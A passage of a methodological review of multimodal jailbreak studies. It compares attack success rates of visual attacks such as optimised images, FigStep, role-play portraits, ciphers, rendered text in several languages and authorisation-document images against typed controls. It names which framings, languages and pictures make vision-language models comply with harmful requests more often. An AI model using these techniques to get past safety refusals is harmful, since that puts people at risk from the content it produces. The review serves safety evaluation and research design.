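| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |

LLaVA-1.6 is the clearest case of a target that the text alone can jailbreak. On AdvBench, the full attack's ASR was 71.5 points higher than that of "No Attack", but the image added only 1.7 points to the text's ASR. On SafeBench, the image slightly lowered the ASR. Neither result is evidence that the image transferred to LLaVA-1.6, although both high rates count towards UltraBreak's averages.

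The three models other than LLaVA-1.6 are better evidence for the claim. Adding the image to the text raised their average ASR from 23.7% to 66.4% on SafeBench and from 4.3% to 45.9% on AdvBench. These gains of about 42 points are hard to reconcile with a general rule that image jailbreaks don't transfer.

UltraBreak's gains still combine the effect of adding any image with the effect of its particular image. The experiment has no blank, noise or unoptimised image, and the results for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking suggest that it needed one. On SafeBench, the simpler optimised image raised that model's ASR from 7.6% to 47.6%, although Cui's group concluded that this image fails to transfer. If that is right, up to 40 of the 58 points UltraBreak added on this model could come from the presence of an image. But the simpler image may have transferred to some extent, so it can't isolate the effect of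 adding an image. On AdvBench, it added only 7 points for the same model, compared with 28 for the UltraBreak image.

Random pixel noise would be a poor control for the UltraBreak image, which contains smooth shapes that resemble letters. A closer control would have similar shapes without the optimisation. The image began as random values rather than a photograph, so the natural "unperturbed" version is that starting image.

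Cui and colleagues found that changing the wording of one phrase in the added instruction made little difference on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and they argue from this that the attack works through vision regardless of the prompt. But every version kept an instruction of the same kind, so the experiment shows that the exact phrase doesn't matter much. It doesn't show that the image would work with a plain request.

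The claim is weaker for commercial models. UltraBreak averaged 32.3% on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 20.0% for "No Attack". The 12.3-point difference combines the effects of the image and the added instruction. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, which would put the 95% interval for the average gain at roughly 2 to 22 points. In a further test on larger models, GPT-5 had an ASR of 26% with the attack and 24% without it, which may be a difference of one request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with the attack (20%) than without it (30%). The paper acknowledges limited transfer to these two models and suggests that a larger surrogate might do better.

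## Putting the image's content into text

An optimised pixel pattern can't be put into words, so its natural control is another picture. Many visual attacks instead use pictures with readable content, often the request itself. Deleting such a picture also deletes that content, so these attacks need a text-equivalent control, which supplies the same content as typed text.

### What a fair transcription keeps

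A fair transcription states the request in the same words and as openly as the image did. It keeps the surrounding prompt, except for any mention of the image, and requires the model to do the same amount of decoding. The typed version should get as many attempts as the visual one and be paired with a placebo image. Text rendered as an image comes closest to having an exact typed equivalent, because a researcher can type the same words.

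Photographs are harder to transcribe. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 prompts whose danger appears only when the model combines a short text with a photograph, along with a typed equivalent of each. In one, the user announces an intention to eat "this", and the photograph shows dishwasher tablets. A typed version that names the tablets tells the model what it would otherwise have to recognise. If the model then responds more safely, it may have recognised the danger more easily, or it may refuse typed requests more reliably. Describing the tablets without naming them would avoid this problem, but the model would have to guess at an object that the photograph shows clearly. Neither wording matches the photograph exactly, so a careful study would try both and check whether its conclusion holds for each.

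Röttger and colleagues tested two models from 2024 on the typed versions. They found that both models misunderstood the photographs more often than the typed versions and also gave more unsafe answers to the photographs. The prompts were plain questions rather than jailbreaks.

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, compared typed and visual versions of adversarial prompts. Their 26 testers wrote 363 prompts with pictures and a typed equivalent of each, and people who didn't know which version they were reading rated the answers. Across four models from 2023 and 2024, the typed versions were slightly more successful overall, although the visual versions were more successful against Qwen VL Plus. But 211 of the 363 pictures were harmless images next to harmful text, so the average is weak evidence about attacks that put the harmful content in the picture. Some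 transcriptions also changed the task. For example, one replaced a photograph of a pop singer with her name, so the model no longer had to recognise her.

### FigStep and its typed twin

FigStep, introduced in 2023, rewords a harmful request, renders it as a picture and adds a harmless-looking instruction in text. On six open models of that year, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *FigStep*, reported an average ASR of 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for plain typed requests. That comparison changes the wording and the carrier together. For three of the models, they also typed out everything the attack contained, using 50 requests:

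| ASR (%), 2023 models | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| FigStep's whole content, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Original question as a picture, with an instruction to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

On LLaVA, typing the reworded request raised the success rate by 28 points, and moving the request into a picture added another 32. On MiniGPT-4, the same two steps added 12 and 60 points. Neither typed version came with a placebo image, so the second increase includes any effect of simply having an image present. FigStep counted as successful if any of five attempts worked, but the unequal number of attempts can't explain the whole gap, because FigStep reached 82% on LLaVA and up to 60% on MiniGPT-4 with a single attempt.

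In the third row, where the picture contained the original question, LLaVA never gave harmful help, although it did so for 32% of the same questions when they were typed. On that model, the picture helped the attack only in combination with FigStep's wording. This complicates the idea that pictures simply bypass safety training.

CogVLM's result on typed questions is a poor measure of its safety. Gong's group found that the model answered these questions by saying that the image contained no information. They correctly counted these answers as failed attacks, but the model hadn't refused anything. Without CogVLM, the average gap between FigStep and plain requests on the full benchmark falls from 37.7 to 29.5 points.

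Later tests of FigStep often compare it only with the plain typed request. In 2024, Gong and colleagues themselves reported an ASR of 48% for FigStep on GPT-4o and 28% for plain requests, but they did not test the attack's wording as typed text. *Beyond Text* (2025) compared FigStep with typed requests on newer models, including two Llama 4 models, and describes the content given to a model through pictures or audio as "identical" to the text. This isn't quite right for FigStep, because the attack also rewords the request, and rewording alone nearly doubled LLaVA's ASR.

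### Role-play with and without the character's picture

In *Visual-RolePlay*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a text-equivalent control with a placebo image. Their attack asks the model to play a villain and supplies an image containing a portrait, a written description of the character and the request. The control puts the character in the typed prompt and attaches a blank image. They also compared plain requests shown in an image with plain requests typed alongside a blank image.

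| ASR (%), models of 2023–2024 | Plain, typed | Plain, rendered | Role-play, typed | Role-play, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam-2K: LLaVA-1.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 24.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.0 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 29.5 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 28.3 |
| HarmBench: LLaVA-1.6 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 39.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 30.3 |
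| OmniLMM-12B | 30.6 | 13.3 | 27.4 | 31.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 11.4 | 22.1 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 6.6 | 14.5 | 27.1 | 37.9 |

Ma's group concluded that the character images are crucial. The visual version scored 20 to 27 points higher than the typed version on Qwen-VL-Chat, but the gap was under 5 points in five of the nine comparisons, and the typed version scored higher in one of those five. One set had roughly 400 requests and the other 320, so chance alone could produce gaps of 6 or 7 points between separate samples. The role-play seems to have worked about as well without the picture on OmniLMM and InternVL.

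Plain requests provide even less evidence of a general carrier effect. Rendering them raised the ASR by up to 11 points and lowered it by up to 17, and the nine differences average almost exactly zero.

Another of their experiments shows that a picture's content can affect an attack even when the attack doesn't need a picture. On InternVL, replacing the villain's portrait with a harmless person's cut the RedTeam-2K ASR from 28.3% to 9.8%. The portrait clearly mattered within the visual attack, perhaps because the replacement contradicted the written description. But the typed role-play, which had no portrait, still scored 27.5%.

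### Typed and rendered requests in seven languages

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested the simplest kind of transcription. They sent harmful requests either as typed text or as a picture of the same text, each with and without a jailbreak system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards. They repeated this in seven languages on three models, using three samples of 140 requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The averages below come from their rounded figures for each language.

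| ASR (%) | Typed | Typed + jailbreak prompt | Rendered | Rendered + jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini: English | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Slovenian | 2 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Average of seven languages | 1.3 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout: English | 11 | 21 | 4 | 14 |
| Slovenian | 5 | 10 | 22 | 29 |
| Average of seven languages | 4.9 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B: English | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
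| Slovenian | 9 | 14 | 29 | 26 |
| Average of seven languages | 3.4 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

In English, rendering made little difference for two of the models and lowered the ASR for Llama 4 Scout by 7 points. In Slovenian, it raised the ASR by 17 to 20 points for every model, and the increases in Czech were nearly as large. How much the picture appears to matter therefore depends on the language tested.

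Rendering had a smaller effect with the jailbreak prompt than without it. On GPT-4.1 mini, rendering added 15.1 points on average without the prompt and 10.0 with it. The increase also shrank on Llama 4 Scout, from 4.9 points to 3.7, and on Qwen2-VL, from 8.4 to 4.9. The same pattern holds for the odds of success.

Derner and Batistič machine-translated the requests and only spot-checked the translations. Poor translations could have changed the overall rates, but the typed and rendered versions used the same ones. A bigger concern is that the pictures came with no text from the user, and the typed requests came with no placebo image. The model had no instructions for what to do with a picture of a question, and any effect of an image's mere presence is mixed into the results.

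For GPT-4.1 mini in Slovenian, refusals fell from 79% to 54% when the request became a picture, while successes rose from 2% to 21%, so most of the lost refusals seem to have become harmful answers. In English, refusals fell only from 87% to 81%. *MUSE* (2026) sent 200 plain requests to several models in every format that each model accepts, and refusal rates were between 90% and 99% for most combinations of model and format. Changing the format of a plain request usually isn't enough to get past the refusals of recent models. Wang and colleagues also compared typed and rendered instructions in MMJailBench, but they varied the pictures as well.

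### Four visual attacks and their textual versions

Azulay and colleagues applied text-equivalent controls to four attacks that require the model to do more than read. The cipher attack writes the request in symbols and supplies a key. Two replacement attacks replace a harmful object or word with a harmless one and rely on the rest of the picture to imply the original. The riddle attack uses riddles whose answers complete an otherwise harmless request. Azulay and colleagues tested all four on six models, with up to 159 requests from the HarmBench list. Each cell below gives the textual rate, then the visual one.

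| ASR (%), textual / visual | Cipher | Object replacement | Text replacement | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |
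| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | – / 6.3 |

The first three attacks count as successful if any of five attempts worked. The riddles count as successful if any combination of alternative puzzles worked, so their success rates aren't comparable with the others. The paper gives no textual riddle result for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The cipher attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best evidence here that most of an attack's success depended on a picture. The visual version succeeded on 65 of 159 requests and the text version on 17, a gap of 30.2 percentage points. Nearly half of the 48 extra successes were cybercrime requests, where successes rose from 2 of 33 with text to 24 with the picture. Misinformation stayed at 9 of 27. With one attempt per request, the overall gap was 10.7 points (15.1% and 4.4%).

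For the other five models, the cipher's success depended little on whether it was presented as an image or as text. Gemini 3 Flash and both Qwen models gave harmful help on at least 84.9% of requests in either form. The image raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate by 8.2 percentage points, which is probably a real difference, but the cipher accounts for nearly all of the success. For GPT-5.2, the two forms differed by only four requests.

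The cipher also has the most closely matched textual version of the four attacks. Both versions divide the request into words in the same way and add the same kind of decoys to the key, but the textual version uses invented words as symbols, while the visual one uses shapes or small drawings. The textual version also had no placebo image, so the carrier effect on Claude could include an effect of the symbols or of having any image present.

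The text control for the two visual replacement attacks matches the pictures much less closely. It consists of sentences in which a harmless word replaces the harmful one, not descriptions of the pictures. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, these sentences succeeded 19.0% of the time, compared with 45.6% and 48.6% for the pictures. The model may refuse less when it infers the harm from a picture, or the pictures may simply have given better clues than the sentences. Testing a fuller description of each picture would help to decide between these explanations. On Gemini 3 Flash, the sentences succeeded more often than either set of pictures, so the pictures weren't needed.

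A language model wrote each riddle as a text description, and an image generator then drew it. The drawing could lose or blur a clue that the description stated clearly, which may explain why the text riddles scored higher on all five models with results for both versions.

### Refusals and misreadings

The ASR also falls when a model can't work out the request, so Wang and colleagues reported a conditional ASR that excludes misread inputs. Azulay and colleagues had their judges label each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives their breakdown for four of the pairs, over all attempts. The last column is the compliance rate excluding misunderstandings.

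| Answers (%) | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied | Complied, excluding misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cipher: textual | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Visual | 45.8 | 37.2 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cipher: textual | 33.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| Visual | 20.3 | 12.8 | 5.3 | 61.6 | 70.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddle: textual | 37.9 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 22.2 | 35.3 |
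| Visual | 25.8 | 67.8 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle: textual | 27.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 | 33.8 | 54.6 |
| Visual | 12.4 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 56.4 |

On the cipher, Claude's refusals fell by 49 points when the content moved into pictures, but compliance rose by only about 10, and misunderstandings made up most of the difference. The raw compliance rates therefore probably understate how much less often Claude refuses a visual cipher that it can read. Qwen3-VL-32B shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its compliance rates differ by only 2 points, but by 10 when misunderstandings are excluded.

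A lay summary on the conference website says that Azulay and colleagues' visual cipher succeeded 41% of the time against a model that "refused" the textual version 89% of the time. The 89% is the share of requests with no success in five attempts. Calling these failures refusals is nearly accurate for the textual version, because nearly all of them were. Doing the same for the visual cipher would give a refusal rate of 59%, when fewer than half of the answers were refusals.

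Azulay's group attributed the lower visual rates for the riddles to misunderstanding. Their breakdown fully supports this for Qwen3-VL-235B, where leaving out the misunderstandings raises the textual rate to 54.6% and the visual rate to 56.4%, so the gap disappears. Misunderstanding also explains much of the fall in Claude's raw rate, but with those answers left out, Claude still complied less often with the visual riddles (16.8%) than with the textual ones (35.3%).

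This correction assumes that the model would have complied with the misread requests as often as with the rest, which may be wrong. The puzzles that a model solves may be the ones with the most obvious answers, and an obviously harmful answer is easier to refuse. On visual riddles, 5.4% of Claude's answers complied and 67.8% were misunderstandings. If Claude had understood every riddle and its refusals had not changed, its compliance rate could have been anywhere from about 5% to 73%. Judges also disagree about what counts as a misunderstanding. Among Azulay's judges, the most common disagreement was between misunderstanding and compliance, at 35.4% of all disagreements.

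A model may also refuse a picture because it looks suspicious, without having worked out the request. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) recommends checking comprehension first, then scoring safety only where the model understood the input. Harmless requests in the same format are a simple way to check comprehension, because the model has no reason to refuse them. If it decodes 95% of harmless ciphers as text but only 60% as pictures, the visual attack is at a disadvantage unrelated to safety. Researchers can also ask the model to transcribe each harmful picture in a separate session, then compare the typed and visual versions only on requests that it read correctly in both.

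Misreading can also distort comparisons between models. Röttger and colleagues call an answer "safe by accident" if it avoids harm without recognising the danger, for instance by describing the picture or asking what the user means. In their tests of 2024 models, Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-2.6 each gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with photographs, but 53.0% of Qwen2-VL's answers were safe by accident, compared with 9.0% of MiniCPM's. Excluding those answers, the unsafe rates are about 15.5% and 8.0%. If a later version of Qwen2-VL had the same safety training but read more of the requests correctly, its ASR could rise.

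## Experiments that vary text and image separately

Most of the controls so far change one part of one attack. A factorial experiment tests every combination of several options for each part of the input. With two wordings and three pictures, for example, researchers send each request six times, once for each pairing. They estimate the effect of a picture by averaging over both wordings, and the effect of a wording by averaging over all three pictures. This keeps a picture from looking effective just because it always came with a stronger text. Researchers can also compare the six results to find interactions, such as a picture that matters only with one of the wordings.

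Wang and colleagues built MMJailBench on this plan. They wrote 272 harmful requests and crossed them with six framings, five types of picture and two carriers (typed text and text rendered as an image). The framings are styles of wording, such as academic analysis, fiction or code. The pictures show a danger, a work scenario, a professional role, an identity credential or an authorisation document, and each request has its own set. That makes 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 test cases, and each of the 16 models received all of them. A model's rate for one framing is averaged over 2,720 answers, and its rate for one picture type over 3,264. Because these answers come from only 272 requests, the margins of error are wider than they would be if every answer came from a separate request.

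Every request used one of the six framings, so the benchmark can compare framings with each other but can't measure the effect of adding one to a plain request. The published tables also average over the other factors. None breaks results down by both framing and picture type, so readers can't tell whether an authorisation document works only with certain wordings, although the data must contain the answer.

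### From no image to a task-relevant picture

Every case in the main grid includes a task-relevant picture. For a separate comparison, Wang's group added three placebo images and a condition with no image:

| Image condition | ASR (%) | Points above no image | Points above blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.73 | 12.96 | 10.77 |
| Identity credential | 45.24 | 10.47 | 8.28 |
| Task scenario | 44.87 | 10.10 | 7.91 |
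| Professional role | 43.60 | 8.83 | 6.64 |
| Dangerous context | 43.22 | 8.45 | 6.26 |
| Blank | 36.96 | 2.19 | 0 |
| Noise | 35.53 | 0.76 | −1.43 |
| Nature picture | 35.49 | 0.72 | −1.47 |
| No image | 34.77 | 0 | −2.19 |

The rate without an image is 73% of the highest rate in the table (34.77 out of 47.73), so the framings would have produced most of this success without any picture. But task-relevant pictures added 8 to 13 points, and a blank picture accounts for only about 2 of those. The content of the pictures added 6 to 11 points compared with the blank picture, and 8 to 12 compared with the nature picture.

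This differs from Luo and colleagues' 2024 result, in which on-topic pictures scored only 0.3 points higher than blank ones. Their texts had already jailbroken several models without a picture, and their pictures only illustrated keywords from the text. Some MMJailBench pictures make the request seem justified, which a picture that only shows the request's subject does not do.

The small presence effect is an average, so it may hide opposite effects on different models. Zhang and colleagues found such opposite effects from a blank image, and averaging their eight results would give a rise of about 5 points, which describes none of them. MMJailBench shows signs of the same problem, since Wang and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5's ASR was relatively high without an image.

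The "no image" condition may also contain images. Each model's rate for one image condition covers 3,264 answers (272 requests × 6 framings × 2 carriers, typed text and rendered text). If the "no image" condition has the same count, half of its requests were already pictures of text, and adding a blank image to those would not test whether the presence of an image matters. If the blank affected only the typed requests, its effect on them would be about 4.4 points, twice the published figure.

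### Which models the image ladder covers

The five task-relevant rates in the table match, to two decimal places, the averages of only four of the 16 models: Step3-VL-10B, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the comparison with placebo images seems to cover only those four. For the other 12, the paper gives rates for the five task-relevant pictures but not for the placebos, so we can't tell whether relevant pictures produce higher rates than blank ones on those models.

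The choice of models affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that signs of authority are especially effective:

| Average ASR (%) | Four models in the ladder | Other 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| Identity credential | 45.2 | 46.3 |
| Task scenario | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Professional role | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Dangerous context | 43.2 | 46.0 |

Authorisation documents had the highest ASR of the five picture types on all four models in the ladder, but on only four of the other 12 models. On Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.1V-9B, they had the lowest. Averaged over the 12, their ASR was no higher than that of a picture of the task. Some models do seem especially vulnerable to authority, but the ladder makes this weakness look more common than it is.

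Wang's group used one image generator for the danger, scenario and role pictures and another for the authority pictures, which show credentials and documents, because the second could produce coherent text. The authority pictures therefore differ from the others in drawing style and amount of readable text, as well as in what they depict. Each picture was also made for its own request, so the models may have responded to the look of an official document or to details that matched the request. Giving each request a document made for a different one would help to separate these two explanations.

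### Typed and rendered instructions

The comparison of carriers, typed text and text rendered as an image, covers all 16 models, with 130,560 answers for each carrier. The attack success rate (ASR) was 50.70% for typed instructions and 40.59% for rendered ones. Both versions included the context picture, which avoids a weakness of several earlier comparisons, where the typed version had no image.

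On average, these attacks were weaker when the instruction was rendered rather than typed. Models misread 4.14% of the rendered instructions and 0.37% of the typed ones, but excluding those cases narrows the ASR gap only from 10.1 points to 8.6 (50.89% for typed, 42.34% for rendered). Typed instructions also had the higher ASR in all 18 of the benchmark's harm subcategories, by 5.8 to 12.5 points.

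The average depends heavily on three models. Typed text had an advantage of 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 on Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 on Gemini 3 Flash, but an average advantage of only about 3 points across the other 13 models. The paper lists the size of each model's gap but not its direction, so these directions are inferred from the totals. The sizes add up to 212.5 points, whereas an average gap of 10.1 points across 16 models requires a net total of about 162. At least two models must therefore have complied more often with rendered instructions, and the three largest gaps must all have favoured typed text.

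Misreading could matter more than the pooled correction suggests. The 4.14% comes to about 5,400 answers, while each model received only 8,160 rendered instructions. If most of the misreadings came from LLaVA-OneVision, they could explain its whole 50-point gap and still be a small share of all answers. Misreading rates for each model would show whether this happened.

### Does the wording matter more than the picture?

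Wang and colleagues call prompt framing the dominant source of variation. To support this, they report the difference between each model's highest and lowest ASR across the options for each factor. The table shows how those differences vary across the 16 models.

| Factor | Options compared | Smallest range (points) | Largest range (points) | Average range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 272 | 13.3 | 95.0 | 73.2 |
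| Framing | 6 | 8.8 | 90.8 | 55.7 |
| Carrier | 2 | 0.8 | 50.5 | 13.3 |
| Task-relevant picture | 5 | 0.8 | 11.3 | 5.7 |

The request matters most by this measure, with a larger range than framing on 14 of the 16 models, partly because a range tends to grow with the number of options. If the options for every factor varied equally and followed a normal distribution, the expected range would be about 1.1 standard deviations for two options, 2.5 for six and 5.7 for 272. Each request also has only 60 answers per model, so chance widens the range across requests further. The table is therefore weak evidence that requests matter more than framings, and it somewhat exaggerates how much more framing matters than carrier.

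The number of options can't explain the gap between framings and pictures, since the expected range is nearly the same for six options as for five. The choice of options matters more. One framing, which assigns the model a system role, succeeded 0.07% of the time on InternVL3-8B and 0.66% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while other framings reached 88% and 91%. Dropping it lowers the average framing range from 55.7 to 44.1 points. The picture range leaves out the no-image and placebo conditions. Including them would raise the range of the average rates on the four models in the ladder from 4.5 to 13.0 points.

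On the same four models, the average ASR ranged from 12.6% for the weakest framing to 65.6% for the strongest. That 53-point range compares with 13 points for pictures, even when "no image" is one of the options. A plain request would probably also have scored low, so adding one wouldn't have narrowed the framing range. Among the options in this benchmark, wording mattered more than the accompanying picture.

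The result doesn't extend to images in general, because MMJailBench's five picture types only supply context and none is pixel-optimised. When Cui and colleagues held the text fixed, their optimised image added about 42 points on three open models. A benchmark that included such an image and used only mild rewordings as framings could easily produce the opposite result.

The paper's claim that the picture effects are "consistently positive" across models is also unsupported, because each effect is the highest rate minus the lowest. That difference can't be negative for any factor, including one with no effect.

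Refusal rates also depend on whether the harmful request is in the text or the image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* crossed eight image conditions with three kinds of text on ten models. When the text was openly harmful, five of the models refused more than 90% of the time in every image condition. When the text was a neutral instruction and the harm was in the picture, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for natural harmful images and from 61% to 100% for rendered harmful text. So the text largely determined refusals only when it stated the harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception, because a harmful image made it refuse openly harmful text less often. In about half of the cases that switched from refusal to compliance, the model mentioned the image before it complied.

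*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) groups adversarial prompts by which part is harmful. Its statistical model estimates the chance of a harmful answer at 25.8% (interval roughly 15% to 40%) when only the text is harmful and 20.3% (roughly 10% to 36%) when only the image is. The intervals overlap too much to rank the two.

### Changing one property of the image at a time

An authorisation document differs from a danger scene in subject, colour, layout, readable text and much else, so MMJailBench can't identify which property matters. Chen and colleagues tried to do that by keeping the instruction identical and building matched versions of each attack image. Before they sent the images to any model, they measured:

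- pixel entropy, which is higher when colour values are more varied
- compressed file size
- the number of sub-images, and whether these were photographs, generated scenes, noise or plain colour
- the share of the canvas taken up by the harmful text
- the picture's similarity to the request according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match

Chen's group attributed a change in ASR to a property only if no other measured property had changed, and few comparisons met this rule. On Gemma 3 4B, surrounding a small rendered request with plain blocks raised the ASR by 9.5 points, and replacing those blocks with random photographs raised it by another 7.0 points. Both effects were highly significant over three runs. But the first step also changed the file size and the number of sub-images, and the second changed the entropy, the file size and the source of the sub-images,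 so the group credited neither gain to a single property. In a single run, the second gain had appeared to be 17 points.

One clause of the rule dismisses a property as an alternative explanation if the property moved in the opposite direction to the ASR. This is doubtful because it assumes that larger values of a property can only increase the ASR. In one series on Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the ASR rose as the file size fell from 166 KB to 131 KB and then 115 KB. File size could explain the rise if the model is more compliant when images are simpler, but the clause rules it out. The paper's one successful attribution doesn't depend on this assumption, because file size stayed the same in that comparison.

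### Two series that changed the payload by accident

CS-DJ is a composite attack that combines three sub-images of text with nine filler pictures. In Chen's first series on CS-DJ, only the twelve-part version contained the harmful text, because the text sub-images came last and the shorter versions used only the first one or four parts.

The second series kept the canvas size, total pixels and file size constant, but it had the same fault. On Gemma 3 4B, the ASR was 2.9% with one part, 6.1% with four and 45.7% with twelve. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 0%, 0% and 20.9%. The increase from four parts to twelve was significant on both models (p < 0.001), and with so many properties held constant, it could easily have been mistaken for an effect of visual complexity. However, nobody had checked whether the images contained the request, and neither the matching nor the low p-value could rule that out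 as the cause.

The corrected series kept the text visible and varied only the filler. The ASR on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 18.5% with one filler picture to 20.8% with three and 22.0% with nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Like the flat result on Gemma, this is evidence against a large effect from varied filler, but the effect of the number of sub-images remains untested.

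### The gap linked to padding

The two renderings of the twelve-part attack used filler photographs from the same pool but scored 60% and 41% on Gemma 3 4B. The 60% version centred each photograph on a white background, while the 41% version stretched it to fill a square. This gap of 19 percentage points is larger than the one effect that the study attributed to a cause.

White pixels made up 84% of the padded composite and 33% of the other, so padding is a plausible cause. But the photographs were also resized differently in the two versions, and separating these factors would require new images that change only one. The figures come from a single run, and the gap is specific to Gemma: on the other four models in the main comparison, the two versions differed by 5 points or less, and the padded one wasn't always ahead.

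Other results on Gemma fit the idea that clear photographs somehow weaken the attack. In the stretched layout, with the same harmful text each time, the ASR was 41% with clear photographs, 55% with blurred ones, 61% with scrambled ones, and 73% with random noise in their place. An experiment that used ordinary photographs as its only placebo would therefore have found a large "content effect" for noise on this model, even though noise depicts nothing.

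### The attribution that survived

For the remaining comparison, Chen's group replaced the nine filler pictures with scenes made by an image generator to match each harmful request. They then reassigned the scenes so that each request got scenes made for a different request. The text sub-images stayed with their own request, so the model could still read what it was supposed to answer. Reassignment left the entropy, file size, number of sub-images and source of the scenes nearly unchanged. Only the CLIP similarity to the request fell, from 0.254 to 0.196.

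On Qwen3-VL-8B, the ASR fell by 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.0), from about 23% to 11% averaged over three runs. The fall was larger with a different judge, from outside OpenAI: from 32.3% to 11.5%. Both conditions used the same full set of scenes, so the fall can't be due to the presence of an image, or to generated or harmful scenes in general. This is good evidence that the match between the pictures and the request matters on this model.

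In 84% of cases, the reassigned scene came from a different category of harm, so the model might have reacted to a second kind of danger in the picture. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with scenes swapped only within a category, and the ASR still fell by 8.9 points.

That leaves open whether matching scenes help the attack or mismatched ones hinder it. Mismatched scenes still depict something harmful, and by a rough keyword search, Qwen's refusals rose from 49.5% to 63.6% when the scenes didn't match. Ordinary photographs offer a partial check. Based on the three-run differences, the ASR is about 14% with photographs, 11% with mismatched scenes and 23% with matching ones. This suggests that most of the difference comes from matching scenes strengthening the attack, but photographs also differ from generated scenes in entropy and file size. The group did not test harmless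 generated scenes, which would be a better comparison.

### Why the result does not carry over to other models

The same reassignment had less effect on the other models. These figures come from one run per condition, so Qwen's rates differ slightly from the three-run averages:

| Model | ASR with matching scenes (%) | ASR with reassigned scenes (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
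| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29 | 17 | −12 (−17 to −6) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66 | 60 | −6 (−12 to 0) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84 | 81 | −3 (−8 to +2) |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 27 | −2 (−7 to +3) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57 | 55 | −2 (not reported) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 26 | +4 (−2 to +9) |

Claude's result is unusable because the provider's interface blocked, or returned nothing for, 41.5% of the requests with matching scenes and 1% of those with reassigned scenes, so the two rates cover different sets of requests. GLM's ASR was above 80% in both conditions, so matching scenes could not have raised it much. Neither problem applies to GPT-4o or InternVL, whose rates were moderate and differed little between conditions.

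Gemma is harder to classify because its 6-point fall just missed significance but also didn't differ significantly from Qwen's result. By a rough calculation from the two intervals, the difference between them is 6 points, plus or minus about 8. The ASR also fell at least slightly on all five models with usable results, which is compatible with a small general effect that is larger on Qwen but was too small for the study to detect reliably on the other models.

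Even on Qwen, the evidence comes mainly from one set of requests. On 119 requests from another set, SafeBench, reassigning the scenes lowered Qwen's ASR from 34% to 28%. This change is in the same direction, but 119 requests are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Gemma's ASR on SafeBench was 45.8% with either kind of scene.

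## Measurements inside the model

The controls so far compare what a VLM writes under different conditions. They can show that a picture makes refusals rarer, but not whether the model failed to detect the harm in the request or detected it and answered anyway. With an open model, researchers can investigate this by examining the numbers it computes before it writes anything.

A language model processes its input in layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector that combines the token's meaning with information from the tokens before it. Researchers study the last token's hidden state most because the model uses it to choose the first word of the answer. Attention weights are the shares of information a token draws from each of the other tokens at a given layer.

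Any image changes the hidden states because it changes the input. That change matters here only if it is related to refusal. Most studies look for a correlation between the two. Interventions give stronger evidence. In these, researchers edit the hidden states without changing the text or image, then check whether the answer changes.

### The image or the training?

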